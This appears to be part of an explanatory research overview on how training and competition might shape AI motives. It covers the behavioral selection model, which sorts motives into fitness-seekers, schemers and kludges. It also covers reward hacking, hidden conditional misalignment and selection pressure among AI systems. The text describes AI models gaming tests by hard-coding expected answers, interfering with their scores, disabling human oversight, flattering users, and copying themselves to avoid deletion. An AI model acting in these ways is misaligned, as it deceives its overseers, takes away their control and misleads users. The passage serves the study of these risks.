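The experiment shows that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the ideas for cheating. A good result after reframing may also be less reassuring than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave such misconduct hidden until something in the context triggers it, so ordinary tests would miss it. Testing the model on prompts that resemble its training, as well as on ordinary ones, would help to show whether the misconduct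 is gone.

### Motives that look the same in training

The behavioral selection model, introduced in December 2025, tries to predict AI motives from what training favours. Its author restates it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. A "cognitive pattern" is anything inside a network that drives its actions. The model asks which patterns would cause actions in training that lead to those patterns still having influence when the system goes into use. It gives three main answers:

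- *Fitness-seekers* want that influence for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want it as a means to power, which they could use for almost any long-term goal.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as making tests pass or flattering the user.

Observing that a model cheats does not reveal whether it is a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge. Suppose a model can pass a programming test by writing the expected answers into its program. Each kind of pattern would lead it to do so, so training would strengthen them all. Once deployed, however, the model could behave very differently depending on which kind it is. A fitness-seeker might look for new ways to interfere with its score, and a schemer might disable human oversight. A kludge would be unlikely to attempt anything so far from its training.

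This argument requires retention and reweighting but, like the contraception argument, does not require blind variation. It describes which patterns could persist under training, but not which of them will form. One suggestion is that broad motives have an advantage when the training tasks are varied. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, that post expresses this idea mathematically. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and each success doubles the weight of every pattern that made it more likely. A general wish for reward starts with a weight of 1, and ten specialised habits, one for each kind of task, start with 1,000 each. The table shows how the weights change as the model succeeds once at each kind of task in every round.

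| | General wish for reward | Each specialised habit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1,000 |
| After one round | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| After two rounds | 1,048,576 | 4,000 |

The general motive prevails because every success strengthens it, while only a tenth of them strengthen any one habit. This advantage depends on learning in one kind of task carrying over to the others, and would disappear if the network in effect learned a separate wish for reward for each kind of task. Other simple motives would benefit too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other kinds of fitness-seeking plausible.

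By its author's account, the model leaves out how an AI's motives may change as it reflects on them, which could turn out to be the main influence. It also gives little weight to the characters that a network acquires in pretraining. Anthropic is unsure whether later training adds goals that do not belong to any character, and whether its own account will hold as that training gets longer. Comparing models that had the same pretraining but different amounts of reinforcement learning could help answer these questions. If selection for reward increasingly determines their motives, the models with the most reinforcement learning should behave least like any character from human writing.

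### Competition between AI systems

The motives of AI systems may keep changing after training, as companies replace some systems and copy or imitate others. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them the drives of evolved creatures, including self-preservation, dominance and a tendency to accumulate resources. AI systems could meet Lewontin's three requirements for natural selection, because they differ, their differences affect how widely people use and copy them, and new versions resemble the ones they came from.

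We cannot tell from these requirements which traits will spread. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to domestication, because people design the variants and choose among them with some foresight. Selection shaped both wolves and dogs, but breeders favoured dogs that obeyed. An AI would probably lose customers if they knew it resisted being switched off.

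Domestication protects people only from faults they can see and care about. If customers preferred an assistant that flattered them, competition would spread flattery even if no one intended it. AI systems would resemble wild animals much more closely if they could copy themselves without anyone's permission. The systems that were hardest to find and delete would leave the most copies, whatever their developers or customers wanted.
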